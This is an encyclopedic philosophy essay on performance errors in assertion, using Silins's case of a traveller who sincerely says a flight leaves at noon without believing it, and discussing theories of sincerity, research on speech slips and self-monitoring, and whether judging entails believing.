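# Performance errors in assertion: when a sincere claim does not reflect a standing belief

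## Saying something sincerely that one never believed

A performance error in assertion is a claim that someone makes sincerely, through a lapse, without holding the belief it would normally express. These errors interest philosophers of mind because they bear on how well people know their own beliefs. The standard example comes from Nicholas Silins's *Judgment as a Guide to Belief* (2012). A traveller affirms in thought that departure is at noon, then realises that they don't believe this and didn't believe it before. They might say, "What was I thinking?" Silins describes the traveller as having "blurted out" the proposition, either aloud or only in thought.

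In this case, you sincerely endorsed a proposition without having a lasting belief in it. Each detail of the case rules out a more ordinary explanation. You consciously endorsed the proposition, so you were not lying and did not pick the wrong word. You do not believe it now, so you did not just form a new belief by thinking the matter over. You did not believe it before, so you have not changed your mind.

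The flight's actual departure time doesn't affect whether you made a performance error. Suppose you have believed for weeks that it leaves at three, and this morning the airline moved it to noon without telling you. Your answer of "noon" is then true, but it is still a performance error because it doesn't reflect what you believe. Answering "three" would have reported your belief accurately, even though the answer would have been false.

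### Assertion, judgment and standing belief

To assert something is to say that it is so and vouch for its truth to a hearer. A declarative clause can appear in a sentence without being asserted, a point that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." The speaker asserts the whole conditional, but does not assert that it is raining. A guess also puts something forward as true in a way, but it is weaker than an assertion. Some claims that people later seem to disown were never assertions.

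A judgment is the conscious act of taking a proposition to be true at a moment, aloud or silently. For Frege, to judge was to go from merely entertaining a thought to acknowledging its truth, and an assertion was the outward sign of a judgment. Silins similarly treats sincere assertion as the paradigm case of judgment in a companion paper, *Introspection and Inference*, though he allows that people can judge without speaking. But even if a sincere assertion expresses a judgment, the speaker may not hold the corresponding belief, as in the flight case.

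A standing belief is a lasting state that disposes a person to think, speak and act as if a proposition were true, even when the person is not thinking of it. To use Silins's example, you most likely believed a minute ago that Paris is in France, although you weren't thinking about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains this kind of state by comparing it to a runner's pace. "Corina runs a six-minute mile" can be true while Corina is asleep, because it describes what she would do in the right circumstances. Similarly, Harry can believe for years that plaid ties are hideous and have the thought only now and then.

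*A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) holds that a person believes something by fitting enough of a pattern of dispositions, no single one of which is necessary or sufficient. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge tends to say so when the question comes up, to look there when wanting a beer, and to offer one to a thirsty guest. The pattern also includes dispositions that nobody else can see, such as feeling surprise on finding the fridge empty or concluding that there is beer in the house. Even a feeling of inward assent does not settle whether someone believes something, since people can assent to things they do not really understand.

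For the flight, the pattern would include ordering a taxi for half past nine, turning down a lunch invitation, and feeling alarmed at still being in the shower at eleven. Silins's traveller does and feels none of these things. Silins denies that the traveller has the belief because believing requires various dispositions, and a single act of judging is not enough to produce them.

Some philosophers reply that nobody can judge without believing, but this dispute is partly about how to use the word "belief." Many writers call a belief "occurrent" while a person is consciously thinking it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Eve, who watches a sparrow take a dust bath and thinks that birds are cute. Silins accepts that the noon judgment could be called a belief in this sense, but his claim is about standing belief. The claim matters to him because of the transparency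 method, in which one finds out whether one believes something by considering whether it is true. If the flight case is possible, that method can give the wrong answer.

### Competence, slips and mistakes

The phrase "performance error" comes from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. Real speech contains many false starts, broken rules and mid-sentence changes of plan, which Chomsky attributed to limited memory, distraction, shifts of attention and errors in applying what one knows. Someone who says "the keys is on the table" while hunting for a coat still knows how English verbs agree. Linguists therefore have to work out the underlying system from data that contain such errors.

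A single judgment does not by itself reveal what a speaker believes, because it also depends on haste, habit and attention at the time. A person can make a judgment that does not reflect their beliefs, or hold a belief that a particular judgment fails to show. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to AI systems that produce text, and warns that passing or failing one test does not prove that a system has or lacks a capacity. A model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

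The analogy with linguistic competence has limits, though. Competence in Chomsky's sense is a system of rules covering infinitely many sentences, so a linguist who suspects a slip can compare it with other sentences that fall under the same rule. A belief about one flight is a single state, and saying "noon" breaks no rule. It is a performance error only because it doesn't match the rest of what this person is disposed to say and do. Competence also suggests getting things right, but the standing belief that a performance error fails to reflect may be false.

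A second source for the idea is the study of human error. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason first asks whether the person intended to act at all. If so, he asks whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip or a lapse. If they did but failed to bring about the result the person wanted, the error is a mistake. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who gives a kidney patient the usual dose, not knowing that the disease calls for a different one, has made a mistake.

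Under Reason's 1990 definition, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* reproduces, a slip is a failure of execution or storage, whether or not the plan was good. The shorthand people often use for slips and mistakes, "right plan, wrong execution" against "wrong plan, right execution", is therefore slightly inaccurate.

Research on slips suggests how someone could come to judge that a flight leaves at noon without believing it. Donald Norman's *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) examines about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. One type is the capture error, in which a familiar routine takes over from a similar but less practised one. For example, a driver who means to stop at the fish store misses the turn because the route is almost the same as the route home, and drives home without fish. James Reason finds a similar tendency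 behind nearly all types of error: when attention or information runs short, people default to responses that are frequent, familiar and suited to the context. After a series of questions with the answers oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke, most people call the white of an egg the "yolk", even though they know which part the yolk is.

A traveller who takes the noon flight every Monday but is booked on the three o'clock this week could say "noon" in the same way. Silins does not specify a cause, so this is only one possibility, but it makes the case seem much less unusual.

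Norman observes that people catch many slips as they make them, and infers that the mechanism that monitors behavior is separate from the one that carries it out. A similar check seems to prompt speakers to ask "What was I thinking?" after asserting something they never believed.

The analogy with slips of action is imperfect in two ways. First, a slip of action departs from an intention, but people do not ordinarily intend to judge that their flight leaves at three and then judge something else by accident. For a judgment, the standing belief has to take the place of the intention. Second, Reason associates judging with mistakes rather than slips. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, he lists judging, reasoning and decision making among the processes that go wrong in mistakes, and adds that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods. That fits a traveller who misreads the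 ticket, believes all week that the flight leaves at noon, and accurately reports that false belief. Silins's traveller also makes an error of judgment, but it resembles a slip because the traveller departs from what they already believe, or at least affirms something that none of their beliefs support.

### Seven explanations for a claim that someone disowns

A speaker who says it is noon and then says "Sorry, it's three" retracts the first assertion, or takes it back. Disowning the assertion goes further, because "I never thought it was noon" is a claim about what the speaker believed, and that claim may or may not be true.

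A hearer needs to know whether the original claim reflected a standing belief before planning a day around it, and an interviewer needs to know this before recording it as the speaker's opinion. Someone questioning a language model has the same problem when deciding whether one answer shows how the model will handle the same question in other conversations.

Suppose Ana tells her brother over breakfast, "My flight leaves at noon", and an hour later says that she does not believe this. The possible explanations follow, in the order it makes sense to check them.

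1. She was insincere. Ana knew all along that the flight left at three, and wanted an excuse to get away early.
2. She misspoke, producing words other than those she meant. Ana had three o'clock in mind, but they had just been talking about lunch, and "noon" came out.
3. She made a performance error. Ana meant "noon" and took it to be true as she spoke, although her taxi booking and her plans for the morning fitted a three o'clock flight before, during and after the remark.
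4. She had a momentary belief, one that is real but lasts only as long as the judgment that brought it about. For those few seconds Ana really was disposed to act on a noon departure, and would have run for her coat if someone had told her the time.
5. She changed her mind. Ana had believed in the noon departure all week and had ordered a taxi for half past nine. After breakfast she read a message from the airline.
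6. She had a divided attitude. Ana has read that the flight is now at noon instead of three, and says so whenever anyone asks. Yet she keeps a lunch date for one o'clock and leaves her packing until after it.
7. She had no settled view. Ana had never taken in the departure time, and "noon" was simply what came to her. Asked ten minutes later, she might have said one o'clock with the same assurance.

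The sixth case resembles one that Schwitzgebel describes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed and realizes at once that he must take another route, but he drives toward the bridge the next two mornings. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right either to say that Ben believes the bridge is closed or to deny it. Ben has an in-between belief, a state with some but not all of the dispositions of a belief.

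The first step is to rule out lies and wrong words, because either can make what a speaker says differ from what she judges to be true. Until then, Ana's sentence is poor evidence even of what she was thinking at breakfast. Schwitzgebel's earlier paper supports the same order. When Joe denies having beer in his fridge, the natural conclusion is that he doesn't realize it is there, but only if the denial isn't explained by outside pressure, an intention to lie or a misunderstanding of the question. Ana might likewise have misunderstood her brother if he asked when she was leaving and she thought he meant leaving for the airport.

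After that the order is looser. Once it is clear that Ana meant what she said, a performance error is the obvious next explanation to consider, but confirming it requires evidence against the four explanations below it. Her taxi booking is some evidence against a change of mind, since she made it before breakfast. It is much weaker evidence against a momentary belief, because a belief that lasts three seconds wouldn't lead her to book anything. The distinction between a performance error and the seventh explanation is also blurred. Silins's description requires only that the traveller lack the belief in a noon departure, so a person with no view at all could also make a performance error, provided that a lapse produced the judgment.

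Ana's denial is also an assertion, so it needs checking too. Chomsky's warning that speakers may be wrong about their own competence applies to people describing their past beliefs. If Ana did believe all week that the flight was at noon, embarrassment gives her a motive to deny it, and she may even be sincere when she does. A taxi she ordered on Tuesday for half past nine would be better evidence of what she believed than her word.

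## Ruling out insincerity and misspeaking

Calling the traveller's "noon" a sincere assertion takes a side in a dispute. On the standard account of sincerity, from John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969), an assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker believes what they assert. The traveller does not believe that the flight leaves at noon, so if Searle is right, the assertion is insincere and nobody can make a sincere performance error. Either the usual description of the flight case is confused, or sincerity requires something other than belief.

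### What sincerity requires

Some problems with Searle's condition don't involve slips. Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, describes Michael, who mistakenly thinks he likes cherries and says "Cherries, yummy" when someone asks. Michael lacks the liking he expresses, but he is doing his best to present himself accurately, so it seems odd to call him insincere. Sara likes vanilla ice cream but thinks she dislikes it, and she says "yummy" only to get past the guards of a factory she wants to shut down. She seems insincere even though her words match her real taste.

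A defender of Searle can accept that Michael is insincere by accident and that Sara is devious but sincere. The traveller then also counts as insincere by accident. This position is consistent, but calling Ana insincere would then not help her brother at breakfast, who wants to know whether she was misleading him.

Michael Ridge proposed a different condition in 2006. As Eriksson presents it, a speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker believes they are in the state of mind they believe the act expresses. For assertion, the condition is a second-order belief, a belief about what one believes. D. H. Mellor had suggested something similar in 1978, that to assert sincerely is to say what one believes one believes.

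This helps Michael, who has a settled but false view of his own tastes. It may not help the traveller, who is thinking about a flight and need not have any view about their own beliefs. Silins holds that judging "noon" gives the traveller justification for thinking "I believe it leaves at noon", but one can have that justification without forming the belief. A traveller who has known all week that the flight leaves at three may even have a standing belief that they think it leaves at three. Ridge's condition, taken literally, implies that a traveller who never forms the second-order belief about noon is not sincere. Young children are also a problem for the condition, since they seem able to speak sincerely before they have the concept of a belief.

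Eriksson thinks "sincerity" covers several conceptions, and one of them fits the flight case closely. Bernard Williams described sincerity at its most basic as openness, a lack of inhibition. People who do not censor themselves usually say what they believe, but not always. Eriksson's example is someone who says there is milk in the refrigerator while believing there is none. Speakers often correct such remarks quickly. If sincerity is just a lack of inhibition, the traveller is sincere, although Eriksson suspects that Williams would have required the belief as well.

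Richard Moran's account of sincerity requires responsibility as well as spontaneity. As Putriningrum reconstructs it in *The Importance of Sincerity*, sincere speakers take responsibility for what they assert and do not consciously hold back a different belief. The traveller is not holding back a different belief, and takes responsibility if they are ready to answer for saying "noon" when someone questions it. Putriningrum objects that people who speak on impulse often have little grasp of what they are committing themselves to. This objection applies to the traveller, who finds a moment later that they cannot stand behind what they said.

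Eriksson also develops a more demanding conception, which he calls sincerity as a communicative virtue. A speaker with this virtue must believe they are in the state of mind they take their words to express, and must want the hearer to believe this too. They must not want the hearer to credit them with a state they think they lack, and they must have proper justification for expressing the state they do express. Eriksson adds the last requirement because of people like David, who means it when he promises fidelity again but has broken the same promise many times.

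The traveller isn't trying to deceive anyone, but may lack the required belief about their own mind. Whether they have proper justification depends on what needs justifying. If it is only the thought "I believe it leaves at noon", Silins would say that the judgment justifies it. But Eriksson also expects speakers to have taken some trouble to make sure that what they assert is true, and by this standard the traveller has been careless.

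### Asserting what one knows one does not believe

Pruss (2012), in *Sincerely Asserting What You Do Not Believe*, attacks Searle's condition. In one of his cases, an earthquake deafens a man who speaks English and Polish. The rescuers are busy with people in worse condition and don't react when he talks, so he wrongly concludes that he has lost his voice as well. He then sees a sign asking for Polish speakers and tries to tell an organiser, in English, that he can speak Polish out loud. He believes that this is false, but he knows that if he manages to say it, it will be true. He succeeds, and he seems to have done nothing dishonest.

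In another case, a robot's owner has programmed it to fetch him a drink whenever he utters one particular long sentence, in which he predicts that the robot will do so and adds that he doesn't believe it. He tries to assert this to Jones, who always interrupts, so he expects not to finish. But the word "robot" catches Jones's attention, so Jones keeps quiet, and the drink arrives. The owner asserted something he did not believe, knowing that it would be true if he finished saying it.

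In a third case, an expert makes a claim and remarks that the speaker does not believe it, and the speaker repeats both. Pruss uses this case against Moore's paradox, the apparent absurdity of asserting something while denying that one believes it, but grants that it does not refute Searle's condition.

The Polish speaker and the robot's owner both have a special reason to expect their words to be true. The traveller has no such reason, because saying "noon" does not make the flight leave at noon. The first two cases are evidence that sincerity does not require belief, but they do not show that the traveller is sincere.

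Pruss's two tentative repairs give different results for the traveller. On the first, speakers are sincere if they believe that, if their assertion succeeds, they will have asserted a truth. A traveller who doesn't believe that the departure is at noon presumably doesn't believe this either. On the second, speakers are sincere if they intend not to assert anything untrue. The traveller can easily have that intention, so the performance error counts as sincere. Pruss worries that both conditions are too demanding for small children.

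A referee suggested to Pruss that a speaker might need either to believe the claim or to believe that it will be true if they succeed in asserting it. Pruss rejects this because the Polish speaker could then sincerely assert both that he can speak Polish out loud and that he can't, without holding contradictory beliefs.

Hinchman (2013), in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, reaches a related conclusion from more ordinary conversations. Sheila has a dangerous nut allergy, and Aaron merely dislikes the taste of nuts. Aaron asks her whether the muffin they have split contains nuts. She thinks it very unlikely and says no. But she hasn't concluded for her own purposes that the muffin is free of nuts, because a mistake could put her in hospital. Hinchman thinks her answer is proper if she has no time to explain, or a good reason to keep her allergy private. Sheila could later say "I never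 believed that" without confessing to a lie or a lapse, because she was applying a standard that suited Aaron.

### Judgment, deception and lies

Schwitzgebel suggests a simpler alternative in a footnote, that perhaps sincerity requires judgment and not belief. He needs an alternative like this because he thinks people can sincerely assert things they do not fully believe. This condition gives the expected answer in the flight case, since the traveller judges that the flight leaves at noon. It also doesn't require the traveller to have a view about their own mind.

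Schwitzgebel mentions another possibility, that some cluster of dispositions is enough for sincerity but not for belief. That fits someone who defends an opinion for years without living by it. It fits the traveller less well, because someone who disowns the claim a second later has few dispositions in its favour. He leaves the question open.

Every proposed condition for sincerity may have exceptions. In *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, Chan and Kahane (2011) argue that counterexamples defeat the belief account and its main rivals. The rivals they list variously define an insincere speaker as one who does not express a belief in what they assert, does not believe that they believe it, does not assent to it, or does not express any of these states. Assent is close to judgment, so their argument gives reason not to treat Schwitzgebel's suggestion as a full definition.

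A speaker can also meet the judgment condition and still deceive. Williams retells a story about St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past. He judged his answer to be true but wanted them to draw a false conclusion from it. Ruling out insincerity in the sense that matters to a hearer therefore means asking both whether the speaker took the sentence to be true and whether they were trying to mislead.

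A performance error like the traveller's is not a lie on the usual definitions, which require an intention to deceive, because the traveller wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Eriksson also requires the statement to be false, but others do not. So even if the traveller is insincere by Searle's or Ridge's condition, or by the conceptions based on spontaneity, responsibility, communicative virtue or judgment, the traveller has not lied.

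Don Fallis's 2009 definition is an exception. As Pruss formulates it, a person lies whenever they assert to someone something they believe is false. A traveller who blurts out "noon" would then be lying if they had believed for weeks that the flight leaves at three, and so believed that noon is wrong, but not if they had no view about the departure time. It is strange to make honesty depend on that difference, which is a reason to reject the definition in addition to those Pruss gives. Fallis has since defended a different account.

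Evidence about standing beliefs does little to distinguish a lie from a performance error. Ana's taxi booking fits a three o'clock flight in either case, since a liar knows the real time too. Evidence about the moment of speaking and what came after it is more useful. A lie is more likely if saying "noon" got her something, such as an early escape from breakfast, or if she said other things to keep the story consistent. It is much less likely if she corrected herself as soon as she noticed the error, even though keeping quiet would have suited her better. If she only thought "noon" to herself, there was no hearer to deceive.

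It also helps to know the purpose of the conversation. Moran imagines a student in an oral examination who recites the lecturer's account of the American Civil War without being convinced by it, and calls the student insincere. Eriksson replies that the question of sincerity hardly arises, because the student and the examiner both know that the student is showing a grasp of the lectures. Someone who later disowns such a statement has nothing to explain.

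### How a wrong word gets out

Even if Ana was not trying to deceive anyone, she may have misspoken. *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (Lind, Hall and colleagues, 2014) describes the stages that most models of speech production share. The speaker starts with a message, which is what they want to convey, not yet in words. They then give it a linguistic form by choosing words and ordering their sounds, and finally articulate it. Meanwhile, they monitor the result and repair it if it does not match the message.

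Speech errors can occur at different stages. In "John dropped his cuff of coffee", the speaker chose the right words but put the "f" of "coffee" into "cup". If Ana meant "three" and said "noon", she almost certainly made the error when choosing the word, because the two words have no sounds in common. Talk of lunch could have brought "noon" to mind at the wrong moment.

Such errors affect few words but are common over a day of talking. *Predictive Coding and Internal Error Correction in Speech Production* (2023) cites estimates that people produce about 99.9% of words accurately. At that rate, someone talking steadily at 150 words a minute would make an error every six or seven minutes. Speakers may also correct many more errors before saying them.

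The psycholinguist Willem Levelt, who published a study of self-repairs in 1983, built this kind of early correction into his model of speech. In the model, speakers monitor their speech through two channels. Through the external channel, they hear their own voices and understand them much as they understand other people. Through the internal channel, they use the same comprehension system to check a speech plan held in a short-lived store, which Levelt included because people seem to plan an utterance faster than they can pronounce it. If the internal check catches "noon" in time, Ana says "three" and nobody learns about the slip. If it doesn't, she may hear the wrong word and replace it.

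The replacement can come very fast. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* (2020) describes Sieb Nooteboom and Hugo Quené's proposal for why. Several candidate words are active when a speaker chooses one, and they keep competing after the wrong one has been spoken, so the right word is often available immediately. Ana's "Noon, sorry, three", said in a single breath, is what one would expect if she had three o'clock in mind all along.

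### Hearing oneself say something else

This picture assumes that speakers have a definite message before they speak, which Daniel Dennett and others doubt. In Dennett's model, possible wordings compete to be spoken, and the content is settled only as the person speaks. Speakers then learn what they are saying partly from their own words. If Dennett is right, there may sometimes be no fact about which word Ana "meant", and the distinction between misspeaking and a performance error blurs.

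In *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback* (2014), Lind, Hall and colleagues in the Lund group tested the idea by changing what people heard themselves say. They analysed data from 78 Swedish speakers, who each went through 250 colour words, naming the colour of the ink and ignoring the word itself. If "grey" appeared in green ink, the right answer was "green".

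The participants wore sound-isolating headsets that played their own voices back to them. An experimenter in a hidden room recorded them saying "grå" (grey) and "grön" (green). On four later trials, he played one of these recordings just as they said the other word, and blocked the sound of what they were saying. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen. It also appeared after four ordinary trials, when participants repeated their own word correctly 99.4% of the time.

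When the recording came within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the spoken word, participants noticed something wrong on 32% of trials, and few of them were certain about what had happened. When the timing was worse, they noticed on about 55% of trials.

Across both timing conditions, participants missed 91 swaps. In 35 of these, they reported saying the word they had heard. In 15, they spontaneously corrected an error they hadn't made, for example by saying "I mean grey" after saying "grey". In 27, they gave the right word but explained in an interview afterwards that they had been correcting a mistake. The evidence for the other 14 was inconclusive. Participants therefore accepted the planted word as their own in 77 of the 91 missed swaps (85%), or about half of the 155 trials analysed.

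Meekings, Boebinger and colleagues (2015), in *Do We Know What We're Saying?*, criticised the experiment because people hear their own voices largely through the bones of the skull, which the headsets did not reproduce. They also doubted that results from such a demanding task would carry over to ordinary talk. According to the reply by Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015), in *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, Meekings and colleagues counted trials that the original analysis had excluded, which raised the detection rate to 73%.

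Much of the disagreement about the detection rate comes from 129 trials that Lind and colleagues dropped because the participant had already detected a swap. After that, people were listening for tricks, so dropping those trials makes sense if the aim is to learn about unsuspecting speakers. The detection rate on each person's first swap avoids the issue. Lind and colleagues give it as 38%, so most people missed their first swap, even though half of those swaps were badly timed.

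Lind and colleagues respond to the concern about the voice by saying that a better imitation would presumably have fooled even more people. They also argue that the task made errors unusually easy to catch, because participants were on their guard and could remember the colour they had just seen. That argument is reasonable, but it does not settle how people monitor everyday speech, because the two words sounded alike and the planted word was the mistake people tend to make in this task. Lind and colleagues themselves would expect people to reject "mat" after naming a picture of a cat. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring*, which repeats the 73% figure, finds the results inconclusive as evidence against the view that speakers catch errors by perceiving their own speech.

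For the flight case, the experiment matters mainly as evidence about memory and self-interpretation. Participants were often wrong about which word they had just said, and some took the blame for a mistake that the experimenter had planted. They still knew the colour, though, and "I mean grey" was the right answer. Someone who misspeaks could make a similar mistake. Suppose Ana means "three", says "noon", hears it in her own voice, and concludes that she must have thought it was noon. Her "What was I thinking?" would be sincere, but she would be describing a judgment she never made.

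### Slips in silent speech

Silins allows the error to happen entirely in thought, but this doesn't rule out the possibility that the traveller merely misspoke. People also talk silently to themselves, and they can make slips of speech when they do. So the fact that the traveller said nothing aloud doesn't show that the error lies in the judgment.

In *Insights for speech production planning from errors in inner speech*, Gary Dell and Gary Oppenheim (2012) suggest saying "thirty-seven silver thistles" in your head and listening closely. Most people report hearing something like "thilver". In a 2008 experiment, Oppenheim and Dell had people recite four-word tongue twisters in time with a metronome, either aloud or silently, and report their own errors. One tongue twister was "lean reed reef leech", in which "reef" can turn into "leaf".

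Slips tended to produce real words instead of nonsense, whether people spoke aloud or silently. People also swapped similar sounds more often than dissimilar ones when they spoke aloud, but not when they spoke silently. Oppenheim and Dell concluded that silent speech includes words and speech sounds but less detail about how to pronounce them. In a 2010 experiment, they found that people again swapped similar sounds more often when they silently mouthed the words.

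Martin Corley and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2011 and did find an effect of similarity in silent speech. Oppenheim then reanalysed the published data and estimated that the effect was about 40% smaller in silent speech than aloud. Both groups found slips in silent speech, and their dispute is about how much articulatory detail it contains.

So a traveller could have three o'clock in mind and silently say "noon". The tongue-twister experiments support this possibility but don't show that it is likely. They involved errors in single sounds, in difficult phrases that someone else had chosen, whereas saying "noon" for "three" would replace a whole word in spontaneous thought.

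Silins also thinks that people may be able to judge something without imagining a sentence. If a traveller judged, without putting it into words, that the flight leaves at noon, a slip of inner speech could not explain the error. But it is hard to know whether a given thought was wordless, and the phrase "blurted out" suggests the one in the example wasn't.

### Did the traveller merely misspeak?

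As Silins describes the case, the traveller has not misspoken, because the traveller consciously endorses the claim. A sceptic can accept this and still say that no real case fits the description, because every supposed example is a slip of the tongue that the speaker later misinterpreted. Answering the sceptic requires evidence from particular cases.

One way to check for misspeaking is to look at what the speaker was trying to say. If Ana was pointing at "15:00" on her ticket when she said "noon", or had just said that she would leave after a late lunch, she probably meant three. If her brother had asked whether she would be home at midday and she answered "No, my flight leaves at noon", the word fits the rest of her answer and is harder to treat as a slip. Her own memory of what she meant is some evidence, but given the Lund experiment, it would be unwise to rely on it alone. A recording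 would at least settle which words she used.

The way Ana corrects herself can also help distinguish misspeaking from a performance error. If she says "Noon, I mean three," she replaces a word and keeps the intended message. If she says "It's at noon. No, hang on, that can't be right," she withdraws a claim, which suggests she had put it forward as true. But people use "I mean" and "sorry" for both purposes, and participants in the experiment used "I mean" to repair words they had never said. Her brother could also ask "Noon?" Someone who misspoke is likely to answer "Did I say noon? Three." Someone who made a performance error is more likely to remember meaning it and to be puzzled about why.

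The inferences a speaker draws from a claim are better evidence of whether she misspoke than the wording of her repair. If Ana says, "My flight leaves at noon, so I need a taxi by half past nine and I'll have to miss lunch", before correcting the time, a wrong word cannot easily explain the rest of the sentence, because she has worked out what follows from a noon departure. The same test works for silent thought if she remembers starting to plan her morning around the wrong time.

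Even this is not conclusive. If speakers interpret their own words as they hear them, Ana could have said "noon" by mistake, taken it at face value, and only then judged that the flight left at noon and reasoned from it. The evidence is stronger if she states a consequence before the time, as in "I can't do lunch, my flight's at noon", since she could not have got the idea from hearing the word. Inferences also make it more plausible that Ana did believe the flight left at noon, however briefly, because the further she gets in planning around that time, the more her state resembles a belief.

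## Telling a performance error from a belief held for a moment

Suppose Ana did mean "noon" when she said it at breakfast, and took it to be true, but retracted it a few seconds later. She may have judged it true without ever believing it, or she may have believed it for only those few seconds. Both descriptions fit her words and her retraction, so the choice between them depends on whether anyone can judge that something is so without believing it.

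### Silins's argument

Silins thinks that people can, and his argument is short:

1. Believing something requires having various dispositions.
2. Judging that it is so is not enough for having those dispositions.
3. Therefore, judging that something is so is not enough for believing it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an opponent has to reject one of them. If judging were enough for believing, anyone who judged would have the dispositions that believing requires, which contradicts the second premise.

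The dispositions Silins has in mind concern behavior and inference. On Schwitzgebel's account, a believer needs only enough of the usual pattern of dispositions, and the first premise can allow for this if "various dispositions" means "enough of them". The second premise must then be read the same way, so Silins can't defend it by pointing to one or two things Ana was not disposed to do, but has to show that she lacked most of the pattern.

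Some philosophers would reject the first premise even on this reading. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes belief more cautiously, as something that "typically" disposes a person to act, so an unusual belief could come and go without disposing Ana to do anything. Mandelbaum (2019), in *Assimilation and control*, favors a theory on which beliefs are mental representations that cause behavior when activated. On that theory, Ana's dispositions are only signs of what she believes. She believed the departure was at noon if a representation of it became one of her beliefs, and three seconds of behavior would be poor evidence either way.

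The second premise is harder to assess, because people can have dispositions that they never show, just as a glass can be fragile for an instant without breaking. Ana did not order a taxi in those three seconds, but nobody could have ordered one that quickly. So the defender of momentary belief can say that Ana would have turned down a lunch invitation if one had arrived during that time. Testing this would not settle the question, because the invitation might remind her that the flight leaves at three. She would then accept, and we still wouldn't know what she was disposed to do a second earlier.

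Silins considers this objection in a version of the example where the flight leaves at 1:20. He admits that he has "no iron-clad argument" against someone who insists that he briefly had a standing belief. He replies that his own description is more economical. We don't need dispositions that appear and vanish within seconds to explain anything in the case, so there is no reason to suppose that they existed.

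This is a good reply for the bare example, since habit or earlier talk of lunch can explain why the traveller said "noon", and the traveller's memory can explain the correction. The reply is weaker if Ana has already begun to plan around a noon departure, because a disposition to reason from that departure time would help explain her planning. Opponents of Silins can appeal to simplicity too, since "Whoever judges something believes it" is a simpler principle than one with an exception for lapses.

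Silins has another example of judging without believing. If beliefs take even a moment to form, a person might judge that something is so while still forming the belief. This isn't a performance error, since the belief soon follows, but it would refute the claim that judging and believing always go together.

### Why judging might guarantee believing

According to Roche, in *Knowing What One Believes*, Aaron Zimmerman finds it "unassailable" that anyone who judges at a given time that something is so believes it at that time. This principle is part of a larger theory, constitutivism, which Zimmerman (2006) defends in *Basic Self-Knowledge*. Constitutivism holds that our beliefs and our awareness of having them are connected by their very nature, and not just by a reliable mechanism. That connection would be harder to defend if people could often judge without believing.

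Christopher Peacocke described someone who sincerely judges foreign degrees to be as good as domestic ones, but whose hiring decisions suggest otherwise. According to Roche, Zimmerman prefers to explain this apparent exception by saying that she gains the belief when she makes the judgment and loses it when she stops attending to it. The same reading works for the traveller, who comes to believe that the flight leaves at noon on judging that it does, and loses the belief on remembering the real time.

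This reading is consistent with most of what Silins says about the case. The traveller had no such belief beforehand and has none afterwards. The reading conflicts only with the claim that the traveller lacked the belief at the moment of judgment. "I never believed that" would then be slightly false but natural to say, since people rarely count a belief that lasted three seconds.

Zimmerman's view is also easier to defend if confidence can change quickly. In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Rowbottom argues that a person's degree of belief may be highly sensitive to context. His example is Kaipeng, who has read the Stoics and sincerely judges that death is not bad, then trembles when death is close. Perhaps Kaipeng became less confident as death approached. But Kaipeng's situation changed dramatically, whereas nothing need change between Ana's "noon" and her correction except what she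 is thinking about. Rowbottom's view therefore allows for a belief that lasts three seconds, but it gives little reason to think that Ana had one.

Zimmerman's principle could become trivial. If the belief lasts only as long as the judgment and makes no difference to anything the traveller would do, then calling it a belief adds nothing to calling it a judgment. Silins could accept that the traveller had a belief in this sense, since his claim is only about standing belief. To disagree with him, Zimmerman has to hold that the traveller was, for those seconds, in a state of the same kind as ordinary standing beliefs, with at least some of their influence on thought and action.

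Other philosophers connect judgment with belief without claiming that they are always simultaneous. Alex Byrne, whose account of self-knowledge needs a close connection between the two, describes judging as "the act that results in the state of belief" (quoted by Roche). A result can come slightly later than the act, so this description fits Silins's example of a belief still being formed. But if judging always results in belief, the description conflicts with the flight case, because the traveller ends up not believing that the flight leaves at noon. Roche avoids relying on so strong a connection. He leans towards thinking that belief consists partly of dispositions, and he bases his own account on the claim that judgments tend to match beliefs.

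Jenkins (2018), in *The Role of Judgment in Doxastic Agency*, suggests that when people make up their minds by judging, the judgment and the forming of the belief are a single event under two descriptions, rather than a cause and its effect. A traveller might find one departure time on the ticket and another in a text message, weigh them up, and conclude that the flight leaves at noon. On reaching that conclusion, the traveller takes the question to be settled. If the judgment merely caused a belief to form afterwards, concluding would be only a step towards settling it.

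Jenkins compares this to a boss who says "You're fired". Saying the words is the firing, not the cause of a later one. The comparison also helps him answer an objection from Matthew Boyle, who argues that if someone already believes a thing when they judge it, the judgment can't form the belief, and if they don't believe it yet, the judgment can at most cause a later belief. Jenkins replies that the employee is jobless when the boss speaks but was not jobless before. Likewise, someone can believe a thing at the moment of judging it without having believed it already.

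If Jenkins is right, Silins's example of a belief still being formed is weaker, because there need be no delay between judgment and belief. Silins's flight case is different, because Jenkins identifies particular judgments with particular events of coming to believe and leaves open that some judgments produce no belief. His comparison with firing someone also allows for this, since a person with no authority can shout "You're fired" at a stranger without anyone losing a job. And his argument starts from deliberation, which the traveller in the flight case seems to have skipped.

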